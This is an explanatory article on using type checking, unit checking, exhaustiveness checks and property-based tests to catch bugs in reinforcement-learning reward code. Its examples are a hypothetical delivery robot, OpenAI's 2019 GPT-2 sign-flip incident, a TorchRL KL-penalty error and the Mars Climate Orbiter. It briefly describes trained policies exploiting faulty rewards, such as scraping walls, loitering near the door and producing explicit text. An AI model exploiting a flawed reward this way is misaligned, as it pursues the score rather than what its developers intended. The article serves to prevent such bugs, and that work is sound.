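# Type systems, units of measure and exhaustiveness checking as defenses against reward-code bugs

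## Reward code and four ways to check it before training

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Reward code is the program that computes the reward, together with the code that passes it to the learning algorithm. In a robot simulator, reward code is often a few lines of arithmetic on distances and speeds. When training a language model, it may be a program that grades text.

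An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to some ending, and it consists of many short steps. At each step the policy, which is the trained system's rule for choosing actions, picks an action, and the reward code produces a number r. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

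*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) gives the usual goal of training, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Return is the sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The learning algorithm receives only the reward values, not the programmer's intent, so a mistake in the reward code becomes part of what the system learns to do. Programmers in other fields use routine tools to catch some of these kinds of mistakes before they put a program to use.

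### A delivery robot with four bugs

Suppose an engineer wants a wheeled robot to carry parcels to a front door. The engineer's notes set six rules. At each step the robot earns 1 divided by its distance from the door in metres, so that being nearer pays more. A collision costs 5, and driving faster than 2 metres per second costs 1. Delivering the parcel earns 100, running out of time costs 20, and tipping over costs 50; each of these last events ends the episode. The engineer turns the notes into ten lines of Python:

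```python
def reward(distance, speed, collided, ending):
    penalty = -5.0 if collided else 0.0
    total = 1.0 / distance - penalty
    if speed > 2.0:
        total -= 1.0
    if ending == "delivered":
        total += 100.0
    elif ending == "out_of_time":
        total -= 20.0
    return total
```

The simulator supplies the distance in metres but the speed in kilometres per hour. It also supplies a true-or-false value for collisions and, on the last step, the name of the ending.

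The second line makes the collision penalty negative and the third line subtracts it, so a collision adds 5 to the reward instead of subtracting 5. The fourth line compares a speed in kilometres per hour with a limit in metres per second, so the speeding penalty starts at 2 km/h instead of the intended 7.2 km/h. No branch handles the robot tipping over. The third line also divides by a distance that is zero when the robot is exactly at the door.

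Python runs the function anyway:

| Step | Reward under the engineer's rules | Reward from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m away, 5 km/h, no collision | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 m away, 5 km/h, collision | −4.75 | 4.25 |
| 4 m away, 1 km/h, collision, tips over | −54.75 | 5.25 |
| At the door (0 m), standing still, delivered | some finite number above 100 | infinity |

The last row needs a qualification. If the distance is a plain Python number, dividing by zero stops the program with an error. But training code usually uses a numerical library's number types. In that case, NumPy prints a warning and returns infinity, while PyTorch and JAX return infinity without any message.

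With γ = 0.99, a limit of 200 steps and the bonus for nearness ignored, a robot that scrapes along a wall at 1 km/h collects 5 at every step, for a return of about 433, minus about 3 for running out of time. A delivery on the fiftieth step contributes about 61, so maximizing return favors scraping the wall over making the delivery.

A reward bug can be harder to notice than an ordinary bug, because most bugs in training code make something visibly worse. Nikanjam and colleagues open with a programmer whose system got stuck at a low reward while learning to balance a pole on a cart. The programmer had forgotten to make it try random actions, and the low score prompted them to look for help. Another common mistake, connecting two arrays of incompatible shapes, can crash a training run hours in, as the developers of Pyrefly, a checking tool from Meta, point out. The crash wastes those hours,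 but it is obvious. With the flipped sign in the delivery robot, the program runs to the end and the graph of the return climbs, because the return is computed with the same faulty function. Someone who watched the robot would quickly spot the problem, but only after the training was done.

(Not every reward bug is so quiet. An infinite reward tends to surface sooner or later, since learning algorithms subtract returns from one another, and infinity minus infinity gives NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", which then spreads through the later arithmetic.)

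### Errors in the code and errors in the wish

The flipped sign is an implementation error, meaning that the code does not compute what its author intended. Suppose the engineer fixes all four bugs, so that the function follows the notes exactly. A robot that parks half a metre from the door earns 2 at every step, for a return of about 170 over 200 steps, even after the penalty for running out of time. Driving the last half metre and handing over the parcel earns little more than 100 and ends the episode, so the robot will learn to loiter. This is a specification error, because maximising the reward the author intended does not produce the behaviour the author wanted.

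The code alone often doesn't show whether an undefined case is an implementation error or a gap in the engineer's thinking. The engineer's notes gave tipping over a penalty of 50, so leaving out that branch was an implementation error. If the engineer had never thought about tipping over, the same ten lines would have matched the notes, and the fault would lie in the notes. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) catalogues real reinforcement-learning faults found in programmers' questions and code repositories. It lists a "reward function not defined for the entire range of behavior" beside the "suboptimal reward function", whose terms or weights the programmer chose badly.

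So the line depends on what the author wrote down or plainly intended. Intent matters because people leave a great deal unwritten. The engineer's notes call for 1 divided by the distance and don't mention what happens at zero. But no one rewarding a delivery wants an infinite number, so it seems fair to count the division by zero as an implementation error too.

The distinction determines how much a software check can do. A check compares code with something else the programmer has stated, such as a type, a unit, a list of cases or a rule. If the mistake is in the statement itself, the code will match it and the check won't find the mistake.

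### The four checks

Static type checking rejects a program before it runs if a value of one kind appears where another is required. The checker reads the source text, including annotations that declare, say, `speed` to be a number and `ending` to be text. It runs in the programmer's editor, or on a server whenever someone submits a change, and lists mismatches by line number. If another part of the program passed `speed` and `ending` in the wrong order, the checker would flag the call. It would not catch the flipped sign, since `total` and `penalty` are both plain numbers and any number can be subtracted from another. To separate them, the programmer needs a nominal type, which is a named type wrapped around an ordinary value. The documentation of Python's *typing* module gives the example of a `UserId` type built on integers. If a function requires a `UserId`, the checker rejects a call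 that passes it a bare −1.

Unit-of-measure checking applies the same idea to physical quantities. A unit type records that a number is in metres or seconds, and the checker verifies that the units agree throughout the arithmetic. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes the version built into the programming language F# as the most mainstream, and observes that scientific programmers have not adopted formal unit checking even though they know the technique from pen and paper. For Python, Chevrot and Olive's *impunity* presents a library that reads unit annotations when Python defines a function, before it is called, and inserts a conversion where the units are different but compatible. This would fix the robot's speed limit if the engineer had annotated both the sensor reading and the limit. The unxt library, according to its *Type Checking* documentation, checks an array's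 data type and shape both statically and at run time, but needs a separate package to constrain the physical dimension. A check on dimension alone would miss the robot's bug, because kilometres per hour and metres per second are both units of speed.

Exhaustiveness checking reports any case that the code's branches don't handle, so it needs a type with a fixed list of cases. A sum type has such a list, and each case has a name and its own data. The simplest kind of sum type, an enumeration, has only the names. Python's *Unreachable Code and Exhaustiveness Checking* guide uses the example of a calculator that can add and subtract, whose code ends in a call to a function named `assert_never`. If someone adds "multiply" to the list of operations but forgets to handle it, the type checker reports the omission. The delivery robot's reward code can't be checked this way because `ending` is a piece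 of text that could hold anything. If the endings were an enumeration and the final branch called `assert_never`, the checker would report the missing tipped-over case before training began.

Property-based testing differs in that it runs the code. The programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. For Python the usual tool is Hypothesis, which by default tries 100 random inputs and reports any that raise an error. As *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) explains, the tool then shrinks a failing input, meaning it searches for the simplest one with the same failure. For the robot, the rule might be that a step with a collision never earns more than the same step without one. The flipped sign breaks that rule on practically every input. A second rule, that the reward is finite at every distance of zero or more, fails at zero. Hypothesis also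 generates NaN and infinity unless the tester excludes them, and its introduction includes a sorting test that passes on integers but fails on the list 1.0, NaN, 0.

The rule to test needs to be chosen with some care, because a failed test of reward code is evidence of an implementation error only if the author intended the rule. Otherwise, the test may just reflect a mistaken assumption about the specification. *Agentic Property-Based Testing (2025)* describes an AI agent that wrote such tests for 100 Python packages, and 56% of its bug reports were valid. The agent is instructed not to test mathematical properties that the code never claimed to have.

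### All inputs or some

Type, unit and exhaustiveness checks analyze the source code, and their results hold for every input the program could receive. If the checker accepts the branches on `ending`, no run of the program will reach a listed ending that lacks a branch. However, these checks mostly cover kinds of value and establish little about the values themselves. An ordinary numeric type includes zero, for example, so it doesn't rule out division by zero.

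Property-based testing checks actual values, but only the ones it generates. If a bug affected one input in a hundred and the tool drew inputs independently, 100 inputs would miss it about 37% of the time. Real tools do better on edge cases such as zero and the empty list because they favour them when generating inputs. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) planted small faults in 40 projects and measured how soon the tests exposed them. Of the faults that the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Each property-based test also found about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test, which checks examples that a programmer picked by hand. A property-based test can be written in five lines, but passing it is only evidence that the code is correct.

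### Python's checkers in 2026

Most reward code is Python. The frameworks that Nikanjam et al. and Thomas et al. studied, including OpenAI Gym and Stable-Baselines3, are Python libraries. The F# compiler checks types and units automatically, but type annotations in Python are optional and Python does not enforce them, so a program with a false annotation runs just as it would without one. Someone has to choose to run a separate tool to check them. If a function has no annotations, its parameters and result default to the type `Any`, which is compatible with every type, so the guarantee about all inputs does not cover places where `Any` appears.

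Python type checkers have improved a lot this year. In *ty 1.0*, Marsh (2026) announced on December 1 that ty, a fast checker from the company Astral, was ready for production use and had become the default at OpenAI. Pyrefly reached a stable release in May. PyTorch, NumPy and JAX, which much reward code relies on, have adopted it, and in October Google replaced its in-house checker with Pyrefly, according to InfoQ's *Google Adopts Pyrefly for Faster, More Accurate Python Type Checking* (2026). The older mypy is still much more widely used. Marsh counts 198.7 million mypy downloads in October 2026, against 50.2 million for the Python package of its rival Pyright, 49.6 million for ty and 10.1 million for Pyrefly. On a standard test of conformity to Python's typing rules, Marsh reports that ty missed 13 errors and mypy missed 109.

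InfoQ (2026) reported that 86% of respondents to a 2025 survey always or often use type annotations. But Meta (2025), in its own account of the survey, warned of selection bias, and people who answer questions about typing are presumably keener on it than most. Many respondents complained that libraries such as NumPy have missing or incorrect annotations, which is a problem for reward code because many of its values come from such libraries.

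The errors a checker reports also depend on its settings. Without a configuration file, Pyrefly shows only errors that are very likely to indicate a real bug or a crash, such as a missing import. Both mypy and Pyright can check that every `match` statement, Python's construct for branching on cases, is exhaustive, but the programmer has to turn this check on in mypy and, outside strict mode, in Pyright. The checkers also differ in how they handle code without type annotations. Posit (2026) gave four of them a short unannotated function that returns text, followed by a line that adds 1 to the result. Pyrefly, Basedpyright and Zuban reported the error, but ty did not.

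None of these checkers would flag any of the four bugs in the delivery robot's ten lines of reward code. Declaring `distance` and `speed` as numbers, `collided` as true-or-false and `ending` as optional text would not help, because every operation in the function is legal for those types.

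## A flipped sign at OpenAI in 2019

A bug like the delivery robot's reversed collision penalty occurred in practice at OpenAI in 2019. A team was using reinforcement learning to make GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how hired labelers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most positive one. The team used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a text. GPT-2 then wrote continuations, the reward model rated them, and the learning algorithm made highly rated text more likely.

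A refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing its results, flipped the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a reversed reward normally yields gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, a term in the reward that discourages unnatural text. The model therefore kept writing fluent English but was optimized for the lowest ratings instead of the highest. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its sentiment was positive, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocuous the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

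### The rating and the KL penalty

The reward combined two numbers:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's rating of a text, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The log ratio is 0 when the two models are equally likely to write a text, and 5 when the model in training is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to write it. The average log ratio over texts written by the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The constant β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

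The penalty was part of the task because labelers judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also kept the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model had been trained to rate. In a side experiment with a sentiment classifier in place of the labelers, the team dropped the penalty and got strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

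Versions of this formula are still in use. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used it to reproduce OpenAI's later work on summarization. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for training models to reason, no KL term, which leaves one fewer sign to get wrong.

The damage from a wrong sign depends on which sign it is. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model could write any of three completions. The team scaled the ratings so that the original model's texts averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so a rating of 2 is unusually good and −2 unusually bad. The gibberish has a log ratio of 60 because the original model would almost never write it. (Continuations were 24 tokens, or word fragments, long. A log ratio of 60 therefore means that each token is on average about 12 times as likely under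 the new model.)

| Completion | Rating | Log ratio | Correct formula | Whole reward negated | Only rating negated | Only penalty negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fluent | 2 | 5 | **1.5** | −1.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad and fluent | −2 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | **1.5** | −1.5 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 60 | −9 | **9** | −3 | **3** |

Bold marks the completion that training would favor. Under the correct formula, the good completion scores highest, with 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Negating the whole reward turns the penalty for drifting into a bonus, so gibberish scores highest. If only the rating changes sign, gibberish still loses 6 points to the penalty and the fluent bad text scores highest, which is what OpenAI saw.

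The team used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles. In the sentiment task, they adjusted β during training to keep the average log ratio at about 10, but the signs work the same way.

### Two flips that left one

OpenAI's account takes some untangling, because it mentions two flips while the result looks like one. If the rating and the penalty had each changed sign once, the total would have been −r + β × log(π / ρ), and the model would have produced gibberish. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R. The penalty then changed sign twice, once by itself and once along with everything else:

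−(r + β × log(π / ρ)) = −r − β × log(π / ρ)

This interpretation of OpenAI's account is unconfirmed. Neither the post nor the paper prints the faulty code, and the team's released code covers only a simpler form of the system. In *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the pseudonymous Writer interprets the account the same way and guesses that someone deleted a single minus sign from code used in both places.

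The mathematics also explains why the output was so fluent. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the best possible policy for a given β multiplies the original model's probability for each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If only the rating is negated, the multiplier becomes e^(−r/β). At β = 0.1, a text then gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over a text rated one point higher. The faulty run was therefore training toward a policy that kept the original model's fluent English but reversed the labelers' preferences. If the whole reward were negated, the total would keep rising as the model drifted from the original, and the best policy would put all its probability on one text, typically one with almost no probability under the original model.

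The bug was an implementation error, because the team had written down the correct formula but the program computed a different one. A check that compared the program with the formula could have found it. Writer calls the incident an example of "outer misalignment", in which people fail to specify correctly what they want, but that label seems wrong.

Human oversight didn't help. In one version of the method, the team collected new labels throughout training and retrained the reward model on them 19 times. One writer argues that the labelers' disapproval made things worse, because each explicit text they marked down taught the reward model more about what they disliked, and the flipped sign rewarded the policy for producing it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this run collected labels during training, but its proposed remedy suggests that labelers were seeing the output. It proposed a mechanism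 like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop the line. This would have saved some hours of training and spared the labelers some reading, but only after the model had started to learn the wrong thing.

### Separate types for rewards and penalties

A type checker with ordinary annotations would have accepted the 2019 bug, just as it would accept the delivery robot's. Nominal types can do better if the programmer also limits the arithmetic that each type allows. In Python this takes a small class for each kind of value:

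```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Penalty:
    value: float

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Loss:
    value: float

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Reward:
    value: float

    def __sub__(self, other: Penalty) -> "Reward":
        return Reward(self.value - other.value)

    def to_loss(self) -> Loss:
        return Loss(-self.value)
```

The rating is a `Reward`, and β times the log ratio is a `Penalty`. The `__sub__` method defines subtraction for these objects and accepts only a reward on the left and a penalty on the right. The checker therefore accepts `rating - penalty`, which produces another `Reward`, and rejects `penalty - rating`. It also rejects `rating + penalty` and `-rating`, because the class defines neither addition nor negation.

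The last method exists because most training libraries minimize a number, called the loss, while reinforcement learning maximizes reward. Every such program has to negate something somewhere, which is why a stray minus sign in training code looks so unremarkable. With these classes the negation has one home and a name. If the learner accepts only a `Loss`, a programmer has to go through `to_loss` to reach it, and a second negation anywhere along the way is a type error. (The algorithm that OpenAI used, Proximal Policy Optimization, does more arithmetic between the reward and the loss. A full version would need a type or two for the intermediate values.)

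Python also has a lighter tool called `NewType`, which creates a named type in one line. It is the tool behind the `UserId` example in Python's typing documentation, and it is much weaker against sign errors. The checker treats a `NewType` built on `float` as a special kind of `float`, so all the usual arithmetic stays legal and the result is a plain `float`:

```python
from typing import NewType

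Reward = NewType("Reward", float)
Penalty = NewType("Penalty", float)

def send_to_learner(total: Reward) -> None: ...

def step(rating: Reward, penalty: Penalty) -> None:
    send_to_learner(-rating)                   # rejected
    send_to_learner(0.1 * rating)              # rejected
    send_to_learner(rating - penalty)          # rejected, though correct
    send_to_learner(Reward(rating - penalty))  # accepted
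    send_to_learner(Reward(rating + penalty))  # accepted, though wrong
    send_to_learner(Reward(-rating))           # accepted, though wrong
```

The checker rejects the bare negation, but only because negation returns a `float` where the function requires a `Reward`. It rejects multiplication by 0.1 and the correct subtraction for the same reason. In each case, the programmer can clear the error by wrapping the result in `Reward(...)`. Reward code is mostly arithmetic, so this soon becomes a habit, and someone who wraps every expression will wrap a flipped one too. `Reward(x)` returns `x` unchanged at run time, so there is no check on the value then either. `NewType` is still useful where values pass between functions. For example, it would catch a call that supplied the penalty in place of the rating.

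The classes don't prevent every sign error. Anyone can write `Reward(-rating.value)`, and programmers have many reasons to use `.value`, because training code has to average, slice and rescale large arrays of rewards and the class supports none of that until someone adds it. PyTorch declares the result of calling a neural network as `Any`, so a rating that comes straight from the reward model has no protection until the programmer annotates it. A type checker also accepts a `Penalty` whose number is wrong. If the programmer computes the log ratio upside down, as log(ρ / π), the program builds a negative penalty where it should build a positive one and then subtracts it without a type error.

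Unit checking would not have caught the flipped sign in 2019. Ratings and log ratios are pure numbers. One could give them units by measuring ratings in points and β in points per unit of log ratio, and the checker would then report an error if someone left β out. But it would still accept a flipped sign, because −3 points has the same unit as 3 points.

Exhaustiveness checking would not catch the flipped sign either, because the formula has no cases to check. The surrounding code did branch at least once, giving a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. If the two possibilities were represented as a sum type, a checker could confirm that the code handled both, but it would also accept the code if the fixed reward were +1.

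### Two rules about direction

The programmer of this reward knows two things about it without knowing what any particular text deserves. A higher rating never lowers the total, and a larger log ratio never raises it. These are monotonicity rules, which means that they fix the direction in which an output may move when one input moves and the others stay put. As property-based tests they are short:

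```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number = st.floats(-100, 100)
strength = st.floats(0.01, 1)

@given(number, number, number, strength)
def test_higher_rating_never_lowers_total(a, b, log_ratio, beta):
    low, high = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    assert total(high, log_ratio, beta) >= total(low, log_ratio, beta)

@given(number, number, number, strength)
def test_larger_log_ratio_never_raises_total(rating, a, b, beta):
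    near, far = min(a, b), max(a, b)
    assert total(rating, far, beta) <= total(rating, near, beta)
```

Hypothesis supplies the numbers, and `total` stands for whatever function computes R. The tests compare one output with another, so they need no table of correct answers. "Never lowers" is also deliberately weaker than "raises". Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a tiny difference between two ratings can vanish when the program combines them with a large penalty. (The weak wording has a price, which is that a function that always returned 0 would pass both tests.)

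Between them the two tests distinguish every combination of signs:

| What the code computes | Rating test | Log-ratio test |
|---|---|---|
| r − β × log ratio (correct) | passes | passes |
| −r + β × log ratio | fails | fails |
| −r − β × log ratio | fails | passes |
| r + β × log ratio | passes | fails |

On the reading above, the learner received −r − β × log(π / ρ) in 2019. The rating test would have failed on the two fluent completions alone, since the one with the higher rating gets −2.5 and the other gets 1.5. The log-ratio test would have passed on that final number, because the penalty's two flips cancelled out. It would have failed one stage earlier, on the sum r + β × log(π / ρ), before the outer negation. Each test detects one of the flips, provided that someone runs both tests at both stages.

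To catch a function that computes the log ratio upside down, a test has to start from the two models' log-probabilities rather than a ready-made ratio. It can then check that raising the original model's log-probability for a text never lowers the total. The test can't require the penalty to be nonnegative, because the log ratio of a single text is negative whenever the new model is less likely to write it than the original was. Only the average of these log ratios, the KL divergence, is never negative.

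*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends stress-testing reward programs before using them for training. Its examples are programs that grade answers, such as one that accepts the first number in a response. A policy can exploit such a bug only after it happens to produce a wrong answer that earns the reward. A flipped rating affects training without any such discovery, because it reverses the comparison between any two equally fluent texts. This makes it unusually dangerous in training, but also unusually easy to find with random inputs.

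### A reversed penalty in TorchRL

A likely sign error of this kind appeared more recently in TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning. The library's KL penalty component is meant, according to its documentation, to keep the policy close to its original configuration. In version 0.7, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.rlhf* computes the new reward as `reward + self.coef * kl`, where `kl` is the log ratio of the current policy to the original one and `coef` corresponds to β. With the default `coef` of 1.0, the good completion in the earlier example would score 7, the bad one 3 and the gibberish 57.

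One version later, PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.llm* has `reward - self.coef * kl`. The minus sign is still there in version 0.9, where PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.transforms.kl* labels the component as legacy. The component's stated purpose and the later change suggest that the plus sign was a mistake. The library's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of torchrl*, list "Fix KL penalty" among the fixes in version 0.9.0, from 2025, but they don't describe the fix, and it may be a different one. A user of version 0.7 could have obtained the intended behavior by setting `coef` to −1, although the documentation doesn't suggest this. It is unknown whether the plus sign spoiled anyone's training run.

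The component came with a small test, an example in its documentation that alters the policy, runs it for three steps and asserts that the rewards with the KL term differ from those without it. Both versions contain this example, and it passes with either sign. The log-ratio test, with about the same number of lines, would have failed on the older version and passed on the newer one.

The version with the minus sign also added run-time checks that the arrays of rewards and log-probabilities have compatible shapes. The old formula would have passed these checks too, because changing the sign of every number in an array doesn't change its shape. The checks are still a sensible precaution. In *Lecture 4* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists shape mismatches, wrong masking and stale caches among the silent implementation mistakes that cause the hardest bugs.

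### Flips outside the formula

Some sign errors would get past both the classes and the two tests. If someone forgets the minus sign in `to_loss` and writes `Loss(self.value)`, every type in the program is still correct, and a test that looks only at the total reward never reaches the faulty line. Because there is only one conversion, people know where to look, and they can cover it by adding the rule that a higher reward never gives a higher loss. A broader check is to train a tiny policy that chooses between two actions, one of which always earns a higher reward, and confirm that the better action becomes more likely. This takes seconds and also covers the learner's own arithmetic.

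Reversed ratings are harder, because then the reward code is right and its input is wrong. A reward model learns from comparisons by minimizing a loss of its own. In the version that Huang and colleagues use for pairs of texts, the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen text scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31, and if it scores one point below, about 1.31. Without the minus sign, training would push the chosen text's score down. Ziegler and colleagues' paper happens to print its four-way version of this loss with no minus sign. This must be a slip on the page, since people preferred the resulting sentiment model's text to the original model's 88% of the time. A monotonicity test would catch the same slip in code, because raising the chosen text's score should never raise the loss.

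No test of that function would fail if the data file listed the rejected texts as the chosen ones. The reward model would learn to rate everything backwards, even though the types, the formula and the conversion were all correct. Detecting this takes examples with known answers, and OpenAI's team had written about 100 sample comparisons to show the labelers what it wanted. A working reward model should pick the team's favorite out of four more often than the 25% expected from guessing, and a reversed one should pick it less often. Team members agreed with one another on the best text only about 60% of the time, so a handful of examples would not be enough. The check also can't run until the reward model exists, and someone has to repeat it each time the reward model is retrained during a run.

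## Mismatched units, from the Mars Climate Orbiter to a walking robot's reward

The delivery robot's speed limit was wrong because the code expected metres per second and received a number in kilometres per hour. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, to the same kind of mismatch on September 23, 1999. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to the numbers in a file that one program wrote and another read.

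### Pound-seconds in a newton-second file

The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels, and it occasionally fired small thrusters to shed the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how large the push had been. On the ground, a program called SM_FORCES calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. The navigation software used the file to update its estimate of the trajectory.

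The specification for the file required newton-seconds, but SM_FORCES wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. Each error was small, but the errors added up over the nine-month flight because the orbiter fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars. Later calculations with the corrected numbers put its closest approach at 57 km, and it could not have survived below about 80 km.

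The unit mismatch didn't crash any software. The navigators began using the files in April 1999 and noticed within a week that the data looked odd. But their measurements only showed the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. Nobody found the cause until six days after the loss.

Unit types might not have caught the Mars Climate Orbiter error. SM_FORCES multiplied pounds by seconds and correctly got pound-seconds, and the navigation software consistently treated its input as newton-seconds. A checker run on either program alone could have accepted it, because the mismatch was between the two programs, in a file of bare numbers. Writing both in F#, whose compiler checks units, would not have changed the file, because the compiler erases units before the program runs, according to F#'s *Units of Measure*.

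The check works if someone declares that the function that writes the file accepts only newton-seconds, the unit in the specification. Passing it pound-seconds is then a type error. Andrew Kennedy, who designed the unit checking in F#, argued in Microsoft's *Units of Measure in F#* that annotations and static checking would in all likelihood have prevented the accident. That seems right, but only with this declaration in place. Without it, a programmer could have labeled the output as pound-seconds, the unit of the thruster data, and the program would have had no type errors. The developers of SM_FORCES didn't follow the written specification, but a type is harder to overlook because the program doesn't compile until the units match.

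A test could also have found the error. The orbiter's onboard software did the same calculation in the correct units and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth. A test comparing the two programs' results would have failed on the first firing it checked, because they differed by a factor of 4.45. But the navigators didn't know until long after launch that the onboard figures existed, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

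### Units as lists of exponents

A unit checker does arithmetic on units alongside the program's arithmetic on numbers. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) represents a unit as a list of exponents, one for each base unit. With kilograms, metres and seconds as the base units, a newton is kg·m/s², or (1, 1, −2), a second is (0, 0, 1), and a pure number is (0, 0, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, so a newton-second is (1, 1, −1).

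| Operation | What the checker requires | Unit of the result |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b | equal units | the same unit |
| a < b | equal units | none (true or false) |
| a × b | nothing | exponents added |
| a / b | nothing | exponents subtracted |
| √a | nothing | exponents halved |
| log a, eᵃ | a pure number | a pure number |

"Equal" here means identical units, so adding metres to feet is an error until the programmer converts one to the other, even though both are lengths. The rule for logarithms is needed because the result depends on the unit. The natural logarithm of a 2-metre length is 0.69 if the length is stored in metres and 5.30 if it is stored as 200 centimetres, and no fixed conversion factor turns one answer into the other.

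The delivery robot's reward breaks these rules. It is 1 divided by the distance to the door, minus a penalty. The first term has the unit 1/m and the penalty is a pure number, so the subtraction is an error, even though the formula matches the engineer's notes. To pass the check, the engineer has to give the 1 a unit as well. If rewards and penalties are in points, the 1 becomes 1 point-metre, which sets how many points the robot earns for being near the door.

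### Programs that don't depend on the size of a metre

The rules guarantee something stronger than tidy arithmetic. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that the behavior of a well-typed program doesn't depend on the units its user chooses. Take a function whose type states that it accepts a quantity in any unit u and returns one in u². Going from kilograms to pounds multiplies the input by 2.2, and the theorem guarantees that the output is multiplied by 2.2²:

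f(2.2 × x) = 2.2² × f(x)

This follows from the type, so nobody has to read the function's code to know it. Similarly, if a function built from ordinary arithmetic takes a value in u² and returns one in u, for any unit u, it can only return zero. A language with units therefore has to supply the square root as a built-in operation.

For a reward, the theorem means that switching from metres to feet can't change which behavior scores best. Suppose a function multiplies a speed of 1 m/s by a weight of 1 point per m/s. In feet, the speed is 3.28 ft/s and the weight is 0.3048 points per ft/s, so the product is still 1 point. The weight must be an input with its own unit so that it can be converted along with the speed. The theorem doesn't cover a constant in the program text that names a unit, such as "1 metre", because its number stays at 1 when the inputs are converted to feet.

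Kennedy's language had no way to convert between units, and it couldn't have had one. A program that turns metres into feet multiplies by 3.28, and that number depends on how big a metre is. Practical unit libraries do convert, so for more than two decades they had no theorem of this kind. Allen added a conversion operation and proved how much survives:

- A program without conversions is still independent of the size of every unit.
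- A program with conversions is guaranteed to be independent of unit sizes only if all units of one dimension change together. If the metre doubles, the foot and the yard must double too, which leaves the conversion factors as they were.

The second condition can't be relaxed, because under any other change of units, converting some nonzero value gives a result that no longer scales as its type predicts. Allen verified all of this with the proof checker Lean.

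Allen also gives a procedure that examines a program and reports how wrong conversion factors would affect its answer. It covers programs whose inputs and results are numbers, vectors or matrices, and it has three possible outcomes. It may certify that no error in the factors can change the answer, as with a program that converts metres to feet and back, where a wrong factor cancels out. It may give a ratio by which an error would scale the answer. For a one-way conversion from metres to feet, the ratio is m/ft, so a factor 10% too large makes the answer 10% too large. Or it may give neither result, as with the sum of one length converted to feet and another already in feet, because an error would scale only the converted length.

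Rewards are usually sums of that last kind. If the formula converts the speed but not the survival bonus, the procedure can't handle it. Converting the speed before passing it to the formula avoids this problem. The formula then contains no conversions, so it qualifies for the stronger of the two guarantees.

### Unit errors in working software

*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that checks robot software for unit errors. Many robots run on ROS, a collection of shared libraries with standard formats for positions, speeds and forces. The team spent three or four days assigning units to 246 items in those libraries, which let the tool track units through any C++ program that used the libraries. They ran it on 213 open-source systems with 934,124 lines of code and found inconsistencies in 11%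 of the systems. Only 3 of the 213 used a library that checks units.

The 11% includes unit inconsistencies that may be harmless. The team judged 40 of the tool's 46 high-confidence reports to be correct. In 33 of those 40, a variable held different units at different times, which sometimes just means that a programmer reused a temporary variable. The other seven were five additions and two comparisons of mismatched units. The team also had no way to count the errors the tool missed, so the true share could be higher.

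Some of these errors are easy to overlook in testing. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"*, which accompanies a later tool for the same libraries, gives an example from a robot that computes its distance from a goal. The code should have added the squares of two errors, x·x + y·y, but a programmer typed x·x + y + y, which adds metres to square metres. The result is still correct when y is 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, and nearly correct when y is close to 2.

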